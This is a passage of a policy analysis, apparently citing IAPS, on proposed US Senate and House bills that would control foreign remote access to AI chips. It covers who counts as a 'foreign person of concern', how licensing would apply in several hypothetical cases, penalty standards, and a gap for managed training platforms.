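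According to IAPS, the Senate bill's term "foreign person of concern" covers the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, entities located or headquartered there, and any "person subject to the jurisdiction of" those countries. The definition also lists Hong Kong and Macau. It is unclear whether "subject to the jurisdiction of" covers the engineer in case A. She lives under American jurisdiction, but China also claims some authority over its citizens abroad. BIS would have to settle this before her employer could know whether to apply.

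If she needed a licence, she would wait about two months for a job that benefits only her American employer. The contractor in case B is a better candidate for a licence, because BIS could approve him for one client and make his use of the chips for anyone else a violation. In case C, BIS could also consider the collaborator's institution, although the professor might drop him rather than wait for a licence. The shell company in case D would need no licences for its American staff, so the most expensive design would not reach it.

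Penalties could be stricter than for deemed exports, where prosecutors must prove that someone broke the rules wilfully. The House bill defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis". That definition covers access by a foreign person, so it is unclear whether a company that carelessly gave that person a login would also be at fault.

BIS could instead license employers for all their staff, as Lutnick did with Mythos. This would amount to a flow-down duty backed by an approval that BIS could withdraw.

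Any of the five duties would also leave a gap if it covered only IaaS, as the Senate bill does. A customer can train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions. A user who failed a check on rented chips could then train the same model on the same provider's managed platform. IAPS recommends adding such platforms to the bill.
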